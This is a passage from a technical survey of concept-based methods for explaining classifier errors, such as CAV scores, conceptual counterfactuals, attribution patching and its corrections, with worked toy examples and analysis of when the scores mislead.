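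The score applies to individual pictures, so an analyst can use it on a single error. For a whole class, Pfau and colleagues take the share of its validation pictures that score zero or more and subtract 0.5. The result ranges from −0.5, if adding the concept always lowers the class's probability, to 0.5, if it never does.

They also learn and test the CAV differently. They use 100 to 300 pictures per concept and train the linear classifier to separate one concept from the others, such as stripes from dots and zigzags. To test a score, they shuffle the concept labels, learn a new vector from the shuffled labels, and compute its class-level score. They repeat this up to 500 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose scores are at least as far from zero as the original score. Unlike TCAV's t-test, this test does not assume that the scores of meaningless vectors are normally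 distributed.

### Searching for a small correction

The methods so far test one concept at a time, or several at one point. But an error can have several causes, and an analyst may want the smallest realistic set of changes that would correct it. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) search for such a set with a method called conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE). A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ to get a different prediction, and CCE expresses that difference in terms of concepts.

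The search starts from a library of concepts. For photographs, Abid and colleagues defined 170, including objects such as mirrors, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes and image qualities such as blurriness. For each concept $i$, they fit a linear classifier to 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it, and discard the concept if the classifier is less than 70% accurate on held-out pictures. The classifier provides a direction $c_i$ of length one and an offset $\phi_i$. Together they give a margin

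$$m_i(a) = c_i \cdot a + \phi_i$$

which is positive if the classifier detects the concept in $a$ and negative if it does not. The method multiplies each direction by the largest margin in the data, $d_i^{\max}$, to get $\tilde c_i = d_i^{\max} c_i$. One unit of redness is then the largest amount of redness observed.

Given a misclassified input with activation $a$ and true label $y$, CCE looks for a weight $w_i$ for every concept:

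$$\min_{w} \; L\Big(h\big(a + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde c_i\big),\, y\Big) + \lambda_1 \lVert w \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i^{\min} \le w_i \le w_i^{\max}$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the explanation includes few concepts. The third penalises the length of the weight vector and favours sharing a change between equally useful concepts. The defaults are $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. The formula favours a corrected prediction but does not guarantee one, so an analyst should check that the final weights change the predicted class.

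The bounds keep the changes realistic. If a concept is already present, with a margin above zero, its upper bound is zero and the search cannot add more of it. If the concept is absent, the search can add it only until its margin reaches the largest one observed:

$$w_i^{\max} = \frac{d_i^{\max} - m_i(a)}{d_i^{\max}}$$

For a concept with a margin of −0.5 and a largest observed margin of 2, the bound is 1.25. The lower bounds prevent the search from removing an absent concept or reducing a present one below the smallest observed margin, $d_i^{\min}$. In the paper, the divisor in the bound for a present concept is $d_i^{\min}$, which would make the bound positive whenever $d_i^{\min}$ is negative. Deriving it the same way as the upper bound gives $(d_i^{\min} - m_i(a))/d_i^{\max}$, which has the right sign.

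Projected gradient descent solves the problem. Each round computes the loss and the penalties for the current weights, moves the weights a small step against the gradient, and resets any weight that has crossed a bound to that bound. The rounds continue until the weights settle. This changes only the concept weights, not the network. Explaining one error takes less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor.

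For the gull, suppose one unit of each scaled concept changes its coefficient by 1 and the upper and lower bounds leave enough room. With the default penalties, the solution adds about 0.97 of water and removes about 0.97 of bamboo, raising the total from −1 to about +2.9. Sky gets a weight of zero because changing it would add a penalty without improving the total. Feet also get zero. They are already present, so the bound rules out adding more, and a unit of feet would improve the total only half as much as a unit of water.

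CCE and the gradient probe treat present and absent concepts similarly. The probe records a gain on a missed member only if the concept was inactive before the step, and CCE can add only absent concepts. But the probe starts from a step that can change any part of the activation, while CCE can use only the concepts in its library and is penalized for each one it uses. If the library lacks bamboo, CCE cannot identify it. Abid and colleagues suggest that automatic concept discovery could supply missing concepts.

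They also describe a simpler variant that tests one concept at a time. It adds one unit $\tilde c_i$ to the activation and ranks concepts by the change in the true class's probability. This is the Robust CAV calculation with a different step length for each concept, taken from the data. The variant has no bounds, so it could give water a high score even for a picture that already shows a lake. If adding either water or snow could correct an error, it would score both highly. The joint search might add only one of them, because a further change gains little once the prediction is safely correct.

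CCE normally explains one error, although Abid and colleagues also describe a mode that processes a batch of errors together. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) adapts the search to a whole class and to individual neurons. It drops the concept library and the bounds and looks for a sparse change $\omega$ to the activation, starting from zero. A positive entry means that the neuron was not active enough for the true class, and a negative entry means that it was too active. For each error in the class, the method selects the five highest-ranked neurons, and then it ranks all neurons by how often they were selected.

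This makes concept labels unnecessary, but someone still has to find out what each neuron represents. To help with this, NeuroInspect adjusts an image until it strongly activates both the neuron and a chosen class. It includes the class because neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the resulting image shows what the neuron responds to in the context of that class.

### Multiplying the slope by the amount

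A concept can have a steep slope and still contribute little to a particular error. In the toy classifier, water has a slope of 2 but contributed nothing to the gull's total because there was no water. Several methods therefore multiply the slope by a measure of how much of the concept is present.

In attribution patching, the amount is the difference between two activations. The method approximates activation patching, in which an experimenter runs a network on one input, replaces an internal activation with its value from another input, and measures the change in the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply both to SAE features in a language model. One of their pairs consists of the sentence openings "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output measure $m$ is the log-probability of continuing with "are" minus that of continuing with "is". The estimate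 for a feature with activity $f_i$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\text{clean}} \big(f_i^{\text{patch}} - f_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where "clean" marks the original input and "patch" the one that supplies the new value. IE stands for indirect effect, meaning the effect on the output that passes through this feature. Actual patching requires a separate run for every feature. The estimate needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass for all features together, which matters because the SAEs in this work have 64 times as many features as the activation has numbers.

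The drawback is that the estimate assumes the slope at one point holds over the whole change. Marks and colleagues also use a slower version that computes gradients at ten evenly spaced points between the two activations.

An analyst who has no matched second input can estimate the effect of setting a feature to zero. The feature then changes by $-f_i$, so an absent feature always gets a score of zero. For the gull, removing bamboo has an effect of +3 on the waterbird score minus the landbird score, removing feet has an effect of −2, and removing water or sky has an effect of 0. With a matched picture, the missing water can get a nonzero score. If the same gull on a lake had a water coefficient of 2 and no bamboo, the effects would be +4 for water and +3 for bamboo.

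Attribution patching also produces a score for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues keep this remainder as a separate term in the calculation, so a large score for it suggests that the known features do not account for the behaviour. In a procedure called SHIFT, they use the feature scores to choose features for a person to inspect and possibly remove.

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, do a similar calculation with NMF concepts. Their measure is the score of a target class minus the score of a competing class. For an error, a natural choice is the true class as the target and the wrongly predicted class as the competitor. They write the activation as a sum of concepts with coefficients $u_i$ and follow a straight path from zero to those coefficients. Each concept's score is its coefficient times the average slope along the path:

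$$\mathrm{CCI}_i(x) = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(t\,u)}{\partial u_i}\, dt$$

Here $M$ is the difference between the two class scores, computed from the reconstructed activation. This way of averaging slopes is called integrated gradients. The concept scores add up to the difference in $M$ between the reconstructed activation and an activation of zero. In the toy classifier, which has constant slopes, the gull's scores are +2 for feet, −3 for bamboo and 0 for water and sky, for a total of −1.

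Visser and colleagues report a concept's effects on the target class and on the competitor separately, because equal effects cancel out in the combined score. If feathers raised the scores for both waterbird and landbird by 3, the combined score for feathers would be zero, the same as for a concept with no effect. Visser and colleagues also average the scores over a group of inputs, such as those that the network confuses.

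In their experiments, Visser and colleagues take the concept bank from the target class. For the gull, that class is waterbird, whose bank may have no direction for bamboo. The definition also allows a shared bank or the competitor's bank, and either would suit this error better. Because the method works on a reconstruction that loses part of the activation, Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the scores.

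### Pulling down the right class or pushing up the wrong one

A concept can contribute to an error by lowering the true class's score or by raising the wrong class's score. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) scores these two effects separately. Its method, CBM-HNMU, first trains a concept bottleneck model, a simple classifier that predicts classes from concept scores, to imitate the original network. It then scores the concepts in this model rather than directly in the network.

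The bottleneck model covers only classes that the network often confuses with one another. A chatbot writes a list of possible concepts, such as "oval petals" for flowers. For each picture, CRAFT extracts visual concepts from the network, and CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, compares them with the chatbot's phrases. The averages of these comparisons are the picture's concept scores $s$. The output for class $k$ is $P_k = s \cdot w_k$, where $w_k$ is a weight vector that training adjusts to bring the outputs close to the network's.

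For each picture with true class $y$ and predicted class $\hat y$, the method then computes two sets of scores:

$$S_{\mathrm{nT}} = -\,s \odot \frac{\partial P_y}{\partial w_y} \odot w_y, \qquad S_{\mathrm{pF}} = s \odot \frac{\partial P_{\hat y}}{\partial w_{\hat y}} \odot w_{\hat y} \quad (\hat y \ne y)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors. $S_{\mathrm{nT}}$ is the negative effect on the true class, and $S_{\mathrm{pF}}$ is the positive effect on the false class. The prediction $\hat y$ comes from the bottleneck model, so if that model imitates the network poorly, the method may analyse mistakes that the network does not make.

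The method takes the gradient with respect to the weights but does not update them. Because the output is a weighted sum, this gradient is $s$, and the scores for concept $j$ reduce to $-s_j^2 w_{y,j}$ and $s_j^2 w_{\hat y,j}$. The sign of each score depends only on the weight, and the square gives strongly present concepts extra influence. Converting the output to a probability first would multiply all of a picture's entries for a given class by the same positive factor.

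Xiong and colleagues add up the scores over the validation set. For each class, they select the concepts with the highest positive totals from both sets, up to the same number from each, as candidates for removal.

Only half of this split matches the one between missed members and false alarms. For a class such as waterbird, $S_{\mathrm{pF}}$ covers the false alarms, which are landbirds that the bottleneck model classifies as waterbirds. The score is high for concepts that are present in them and support the wrong class. Vitry and colleagues likewise use the false-alarm half of the interaction score to look for support that a correction would remove.

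The other halves differ in which pictures they use and which concepts they score highly. $S_{\mathrm{nT}}$ uses all pictures of the confused classes, including those the model gets right, while the interaction score uses only class members the model misses. $S_{\mathrm{nT}}$ also gives higher values to concepts that are present and count against the true class, and the interaction score to concepts that are absent and would support that class.

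In the gull example, suppose the waterbird weights for feet, water, bamboo and sky are 0.5, 1, −1 and 0, and the landbird weights are the same with opposite signs. Bamboo then gets 2.25 both for lowering "waterbird" and for raising "landbird", feet get −2 and water gets 0. With the gradient probe, the gull counted towards water's score for "waterbird" and bamboo's for "landbird". Both methods can identify bamboo from this picture, but only the probe can identify the missing water.

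In practice, the contrast is less sharp because CLIP rarely gives a similarity of exactly zero. An absent concept can still contribute a little to $S_{\mathrm{nT}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{pF}}$, and these small amounts accumulate over thousands of pictures.

### A comparison without gradients

All these calculations need access to a model's internals and some effort to set up. A much simpler approach is to compare the average concept scores of right and wrong predictions. In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) use this comparison to correct errors in models that pass information between related concepts. They call it lazy intervention.

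For each class $j$, they collect the concept scores of the members that the model classifies correctly, $\mathcal{R}^j$, and of those it misses, $\mathcal{W}^j$. The difference between the averages is

$$d^j = \operatorname{mean}(\mathcal{R}^j) - \operatorname{mean}(\mathcal{W}^j)$$

Xu and colleagues add the vector $d^j$ to the concept scores of the misclassified members and rerun the rest of the model. When the dataset has concept labels, they change only the scores of concepts that the model got wrong. The entries of $d^j$ can also serve as an explanation, although Xu and colleagues do not present them as one. A large positive entry means that a concept is common in correctly classified members and rare in misclassified ones.

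Suppose correctly classified waterbirds have average coefficients of 2.2 for feet, 1.8 for water, 0.1 for bamboo and 1.0 for sky, and missed waterbirds have 1.9, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3, 1.6, −1.1 and 0.6. Water and bamboo differ most, as they should. But sky scores twice as high as feet, although the classifier ignores sky, because pictures of open water usually show more sky than pictures of forests.

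The gradient score for sky is zero, which is the main reason to expect gradient methods to do better than the comparison of averages. The comparison is still a useful baseline. It requires only concept scores, true labels and predictions, so an analyst could even apply it to a service that returns only a predicted class, using concept scores from a separate model. If a gradient method cannot outperform this baseline on errors with a known cause, the gradient has added nothing. The interaction score could fairly be tested the same way.

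### What each method requires

In the table, "true class" means the correct label of each input under study. Methods that explain any prediction, right or wrong, need the true class only to identify errors.

| Method | Source of concepts | Step | One error or many | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient probe, Vitry and colleagues | NMF on image patches | One finite step along the loss gradient | Many, averaged by type of error | True class |
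| TCAV, Kim and colleagues | Example pictures | Infinitesimal | All members of a class | True class, concept examples |
| Concept Gradient, Bai and colleagues | Model trained to predict the concept | Infinitesimal | One input; scores can be combined | Concept labels; true class to find errors |
| Robust CAV, Pfau and colleagues | Example pictures | Finite, fixed length | One input or all members of a class | Concept examples; true class to find errors |
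| CCE, Abid and colleagues | Example pictures | Finite, found by search | One error or a batch | True class, concept examples |
| CCE, one concept at a time, Abid and colleagues | Example pictures | Finite, largest amount observed | One error | True class, concept examples |
| NeuroInspect, Ju and colleagues | Single neurons | Finite, found by search | One error, then all missed members of a class | True class |
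| Attribution patching, Marks and colleagues | SAE features | Infinitesimal slope times a finite change | One input or pair, or an average | An output measure; true class to find errors |
| Contrastive concept importance, Visser and colleagues | NMF on activations | Slopes averaged over a finite path | One input, or an average over a group | Two classes to compare; true class to find errors |
| CBM-HNMU, Xiong and colleagues | Phrases from a chatbot, matched by CLIP | Infinitesimal slope times weight and concept score | Many, added up by class | True class |
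| Difference in means, Xu and colleagues | Scores in a concept bottleneck model | None | Many, by class | True class; concept labels optional |

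## Theory: what the scores measure and when they mislead

An analyst can compute a concept score correctly and still misread it, because the score may measure something other than what its name suggests, the gradient may poorly predict how the classifier would respond, or the concept direction may mix several things. Much about the interaction score can be worked out with algebra, because Vitry and colleagues place the gradient probe just before the final layer, and everything after that point is linear.

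### A long step before a linear layer

The derivation below follows from their published equations but is not a finding of their paper. Let the final layer compute $h(a) = Va + b$, where the matrix $V$ has one row of weights per class. Let $p$ hold the predicted probabilities, and let $e_y$ be a vector with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is $p - e_y$. By the chain rule, its slope with respect to the activation is $V^\top(p - e_y)$, so the probe becomes

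$$a' = a + d\,V^\top (e_y - p)$$

With two classes, the entries of $e_y - p$ are $1 - p_y$ for the true class and $-(1 - p_y)$ for the other. If $q = V_{\text{waterbird}} - V_{\text{landbird}}$ is the difference between the two rows of weights, every missed waterbird moves by $d(1 - p_y)\,q$ and every false alarm by $-d(1 - p_y)\,q$. Within each type of error, the image affects only the length of the step, and the longest step is at most twice the shortest because the true class has a probability below 0.5 in every error.

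At a step size of 20,000, this shift is much larger than the original activation. The Waterbirds classifier is a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 512 activations before the final layer. The PyTorch software library initializes the weights of such a layer to values between about −0.044 and 0.044. If the trained weights are of similar size, a typical entry of $q$ is about 0.04, and the step changes the corresponding activation by 400 or more. Activations in this layer are usually closer to 1.

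After clipping, the vector for a missed waterbird is nearly a scaled copy of the positive entries of $q$, with zeros elsewhere. The vector for a false alarm is nearly a scaled copy of the positive entries of $-q$. Scaling an activation scales all its concept coefficients equally and doesn't change which ones are above zero. Nearly all missed waterbirds therefore have the same active concepts as each other, whatever the photographs showed, and the same is true among false alarms.

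### What a score above 0.55 requires

Let $\rho_{\mathrm{FN}}$ and $\rho_{\mathrm{FP}}$ be the shares of missed members and false alarms in which a concept is active before the step, and let $\rho'_{\mathrm{FN}}$ and $\rho'_{\mathrm{FP}}$ be the shares afterwards. Rearranging the definition of the interaction score gives

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\rho'_{\mathrm{FN}} - \rho'_{\mathrm{FP}}) + (\rho_{\mathrm{FP}} - \rho_{\mathrm{FN}})\big]$$

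This holds exactly for any classifier and any step size. With two classes and a very long step, the shares after the step approach two constants, $A^+$ for missed members and $A^-$ for false alarms. Each is 1 if the concept is active after the step and 0 if it is not:

$$S \to \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A^+ - A^-) + (\rho_{\mathrm{FP}} - \rho_{\mathrm{FN}})\big]$$

Both constants depend only on the final layer's weights and the concept bank, so an analyst could compute them without looking at any errors. The errors affect the score only through the activity gap, $\rho_{\mathrm{FP}} - \rho_{\mathrm{FN}}$, which compares how often the concept is active in false alarms and in missed members.

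We call a concept favoured by the final layer if $A^+ = 1$ and $A^- = 0$. Any other concept has a limiting score of at most 0.5. A favoured concept scores above the threshold of 0.55 if its activity gap exceeds 0.10, that is, if it is over ten percentage points more common in false alarms than in missed members.

That threshold is low, because a favoured concept that is equally common in both kinds of error already scores 0.5. Based on its accuracy figures, the Waterbirds classifier probably misses about 80 waterbirds and raises about 135 false alarms in the standard validation set. For a concept active in half of the errors of each kind, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.07, so a favoured concept with no real gap would pass the threshold by chance about one time in 13.

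The limit also drops information about how strongly the classifier uses a concept. In the toy classifier, sky has a weight of zero, so the probe never changes it. If its weight were 0.01, a two-hundredth of water's, a step of 20,000 would add about 146 units of sky to the gull and remove any ordinary amount of sky from a false alarm. If sky were active in 60% of false alarms and 40% of missed waterbirds, it would then score 0.6, the same as water would with those percentages. In a real bank, overlap between the directions could prevent some of these switches, because stronger concepts may absorb a weak one, but the score still wouldn't measure strength directly.

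The limit would explain why Vitry and colleagues saw the score level off at long steps, since the active concepts no longer depend on the step size. A more direct check is that, after the probe, the concept coefficients of all missed waterbirds should be nearly proportional to one another.

With more than two classes, the direction of the step depends on which wrong classes receive probability. In Colored MNIST, the activation for a 1 mistaken for a 7 moves roughly along the difference between the weights for 1 and 7, while the activation for a 1 mistaken for a 4 moves along a different line. As a result, the shares after the step can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. At an earlier layer, the gradient passes through more nonlinear operations, so its direction can differ from one image to the next. With a shorter step, much of the original activation remains, and the probe removes a concept from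 a false alarm only if the concept's weight is large enough relative to its amount. In all these cases, a score above 0.55 still requires an activity gap above 0.10, because the difference between the shares after the step can never exceed 1.

Given the algebra, a simple test is to rank the concepts by the activity gap alone. Among favoured concepts, the limiting score and the gap give the same order. The rankings can differ only where a concept with a large gap is not favoured, and this should be uncommon, since false alarms are by definition inputs that contain a lot of what the final layer favours. The control experiment by Vitry and colleagues removes randomly chosen concepts, so it can't show whether the gradient improves on the gap. A fair comparison would use the same banks and errors, and also include the gap restricted to favoured concepts, which requires the weights but no gradients.

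### Concepts that cancel noise

A classifier can depend on a concept that has no correlation with the class. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two features. The first is the class signal plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. On its own, $x_2$ does not predict the class, but $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly, so the best classifier gives $x_2$ a weight of −1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In a bird classifier, the activation for bird shape might also rise in bright photographs, and a negative weight on brightness could correct for this.

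For a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so it gives the suppressor a large score. In a more general version of the example, the two features have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and their noise has correlation $c$. The best weight on $x_2$ is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight on $x_1$. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the two weights are almost equal in size. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that other popular attribution methods also reduce to the weight vector in linear models.

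Wilming and colleagues count this as a failure because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the class. That requirement seems too strict if the claim is only that the output depends on a concept. The output does depend on brightness, and deleting brightness would make the classifier worse. Their calculations show that tests based on deleting or shuffling a feature also give $x_2$ a nonzero score. The example does show that a steep slope is not enough to infer a spurious correlation. Brightness would be neither spurious nor intrinsic, and removing it to repair the classifier would be a mistake.

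The activity gap does not have this problem, at least in the idealised case. With the best weights, the formulas imply that $x_2$ is independent of the classifier's output given the true class. Therefore $x_2$ has the same distribution in missed members as in false alarms, its gap is zero, and its limiting interaction score is at most 0.5. A trained network will not have exactly the best weights, so a small gap could remain.

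### Faint stripes and hidden feet

The argument from asymmetry assumes that missed members usually contain the intrinsic concepts and that false alarms usually lack them. Abid and colleagues report a counterexample to the first assumption, in which a network mistook a zebra for an African hunting dog and their method attributed the error to faint stripes. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) provides another, using a method that generates an altered image the network would classify correctly and shows which concepts changed. A network had labelled a brambling, a kind of finch, as a junco. The correction added an orange chest and a blue-grey head, changed the feather pattern slightly, and made the head look less like a junco's. The brambling in the photograph apparently lacked the usual marks of its species.

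False alarms can also contain intrinsic concepts. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (2021) describes a network that classified any horse-like animal with stripes as a zebra, including the quagga, an extinct animal with brownish colouring. If the zebra class is meant to exclude quaggas, the quagga is a false alarm that contains stripes, a concept intrinsic to zebras.

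Together, the two can make stripes look spurious. Suppose stripes are active in three of ten missed zebras and seven of ten false alarms, and the final layer weights them towards "zebra". The limiting score is then ½(1 + 0.7 − 0.3) = 0.7, well above the threshold.

This does not require a strange dataset. Imagine a waterbird classifier that uses webbed feet and no background at all, tested on 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds. Feet are visible in 900 of the waterbirds, and 100 of the landbirds have something that resembles webbed feet. The classifier errs on 2% of the birds whose feet match their class and on half of the rest:

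| | Errors with the feet concept active | Errors without it | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed waterbirds | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| False alarms | 50 | 18 | 74% |

The classifier is 93% accurate and has learned nothing spurious, yet webbed feet would score about 0.74 because of a selection effect. Errors are the cases where the evidence a classifier relies on pointed the wrong way, so any concept it relies on heavily will tend to be absent from the class members it misses and present in its false alarms. In this symmetric example, waterbirds with visible feet outnumber those without by nine to one, so the gap is positive when the classifier is more than nine times as likely to miss a waterbird whose feet aren't visible as one whose feet are.

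The argument from asymmetry therefore works best for a classifier that relies much more on a spurious concept than on the intrinsic ones. As reliance on the spurious concept falls, more of the remaining errors come from weak intrinsic evidence. Vitry and colleagues found some concepts that scored above 0.55, but none above 0.7, in networks trained on digits whose colours were uncorrelated with the class.

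The score also depends on how faint the stripes are. If their coefficient is exactly zero, the probe can switch them on and raise their score. If it is slightly above zero, they count as present, and strengthening them adds nothing to their score, even though their weakness caused the error. Abid and colleagues describe a search for a small correction in which the analyst can raise the cut-off for counting a concept as present, for example to the average margin of pictures containing the concept. The search can then strengthen faint stripes.

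Comparing all members of a class with all non-members offers some protection. A concept that is equally common in both groups is unlikely to be intrinsic to the class. If each bird appears equally often on both backgrounds in the audit set, this comparison would distinguish water from webbed feet. It would not help if the audit set had the same skew as the training data, because water would also be more common among waterbirds. The other protection is a person who looks at the patches, recognises the stripes and decides to keep them. Without this step, the automatic version of the method removes every concept above the threshold.

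### How accurately a slope predicts a change

The class scores are a linear function of the last layer's inputs, so gradients with respect to those inputs predict changes in the scores exactly, for a step of any size. Predictions from gradients at earlier layers can be inexact, which affects every method that uses them.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example from attention, the mechanism that moves information between words in a language model. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. If they are $4x$ and $5x$, their product is $20x^2$, which is 180 at $x = 3$. Setting $x$ to zero therefore lowers the product by 180. The slope at $x = 3$ is 120, and multiplying it by the change of −3 predicts a fall of 360, twice the true value.

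Most measurements of this error come from language models, where attribution patching uses slopes to estimate the results of activation patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The correlation was weak. A straight line through the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the true effects ($R^2$ = 0.27), and its slope of 0.53 suggests that the estimates were about twice as large as the effects. When they gradually moved one badly estimated activation from its old value to its new one, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, which the slope at the starting point did not reflect.

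Estimates with inaccurate sizes can still produce a useful ranking. On average over three tasks, ranking connections by the estimates was better than a slower method based on activation patching at recovering the parts of the network that earlier studies had identified. Syed and colleagues advise using the estimates for a first selection and then the slower method.

That advice works only if the first selection does not discard anything important. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways in which it can:

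- Attention weights can saturate. When one word already receives nearly all the attention, small changes have almost no effect and the slope is close to zero, but replacing the activation entirely may redirect the attention.
- Opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1.

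For saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Both changes reduced the number of important components the method missed in the language model Pythia-12B. To look for any it still misses, they replace random groups of low-ranked components and measure the effect.

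Activation patching is also an imperfect standard, because it can miss concepts that substitute for one another. In an example from Edin and colleagues, two words carry the same information and each receives half of the attention. Suppressing either one leaves the output unchanged because attention shifts to the other. The gradient is near zero for both, and replacing one at a time also has no effect. The output changes only when both are suppressed. The same could happen in an image classifier if bamboo and leaf litter were each enough to produce "landbird". A method that tests one concept at a time would miss both.

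### Correcting the estimates

The leading error of a slope has a known form. For an output measure $M$, an activation $a$ and a replacement $a + \delta$, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the difference between the true change and the estimate as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which describe how the slope changes. The remainder $\Phi$ shrinks with the cube of the length of $\delta$. In the example of $20x^2$, the second derivative is 40 and $\delta$ is −3, so the first term is +180. Adding it to the estimate of −360 gives −180, the exact answer.

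Computing the whole matrix would be impractical, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$, which takes one more backward pass. The same quantity indicates how far to trust the original estimate $\hat\Delta$. The reliability score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The score compares the leading error with the estimate, so low values are good. In the example it is 0.5, because the error is half as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that inaccurate. The score is therefore better for deciding which components to recheck than which to discard.

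Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the output through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

For large replacements, even a second-order correction can overshoot, so they also divide the replacement into several smaller steps and correct each one. The table shows some of their results. Each error is an average over the five components with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

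| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

Among the larger models, the correction reduced error the most on Llama-3.1-8B, by 82% in the best case. On the same model, the estimates for factual recall hardly improved, and on Pythia-410M a single correction more than doubled the error. The correction can still change which components an analyst notices. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had already indicated that the original estimate was suspect.

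In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (October 2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang took a different approach that requires no second derivatives. They noticed that many estimates for a given input are wrong in the same direction, so they measure the true effects of a small representative sample of components and add the median error to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings.

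Errors also recur from one input to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured each component's typical error on some inputs and used it to correct the component's estimated average effect on others. This cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on two models for factual recall, but raised it by 52% in one of the name-choosing experiments, probably because the measured inputs were not representative.

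These figures are for attention heads and neurons in language models, and do not measure the error for concept directions in an image classifier. SAE features may add to that error because the encoder's ReLU is another source of curvature. Zhang and Wang leave the size of this effect to later work. An analyst who scores concepts at an earlier layer should therefore check the highest-ranked ones by actually replacing them, and also test a random sample of low-ranked ones, because a slope near zero is weak evidence that a concept has no effect.

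### Directions that stand for more than their name

An exact gradient is of little use if the concept direction is wrong. Most of the evidence on this concerns CAVs, the directions that an analyst learns from pictures with and without a concept.

Some of the variation is sampling noise, because each run uses different random pictures and so produces a different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the vector's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, so using four times as many would halve the typical deviation. Using more pictures does not help if the vector converges to the wrong direction.

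Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed that a classifier can detect a concept without being trained on any real examples of it. They first trained a linear classifier to detect a concept such as "horse" in the activations of an image network, and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly labelled "horse". They then trained a second classifier on those pictures as if they did show horses. Across 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two different concepts that often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44.

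CAVs used to find spurious correlations can themselves rely on such correlations, just as the classifier under study can. A CAV for "horse" may partly represent fields and fences, even if its accuracy is high. Abid and colleagues discard concepts whose classifiers fall below 70% accuracy, but the average classifier trained without its concept would have passed that threshold, although the networks and layers differ.

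Part of the problem is that the linear classifier is trained to separate the two sets of pictures, so its direction also uses activations that merely cancel noise, like the suppressor variable above. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose using the difference between the average activations of the two sets instead. They tested both methods on datasets where they knew the true direction because they could add a concept to a picture or remove it. In every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the difference in averages was closer to the true direction, even though the usual CAVs separated the pictures better. It also takes less compute. But it still includes anything else that differs between the sets, such as boats in the pictures of water.

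Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied the consequences for TCAV, which scores a concept by how often its slope is positive across a class. They used Elements, a set of artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, and trained networks on versions with different correlations. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes. TCAV then gave red a high score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so it probably didn't need red. Red scored highly because its vector had become similar to the vector for triangle. An analyst who took the score as evidence that the network used red as a shortcut would probably have been wrong.

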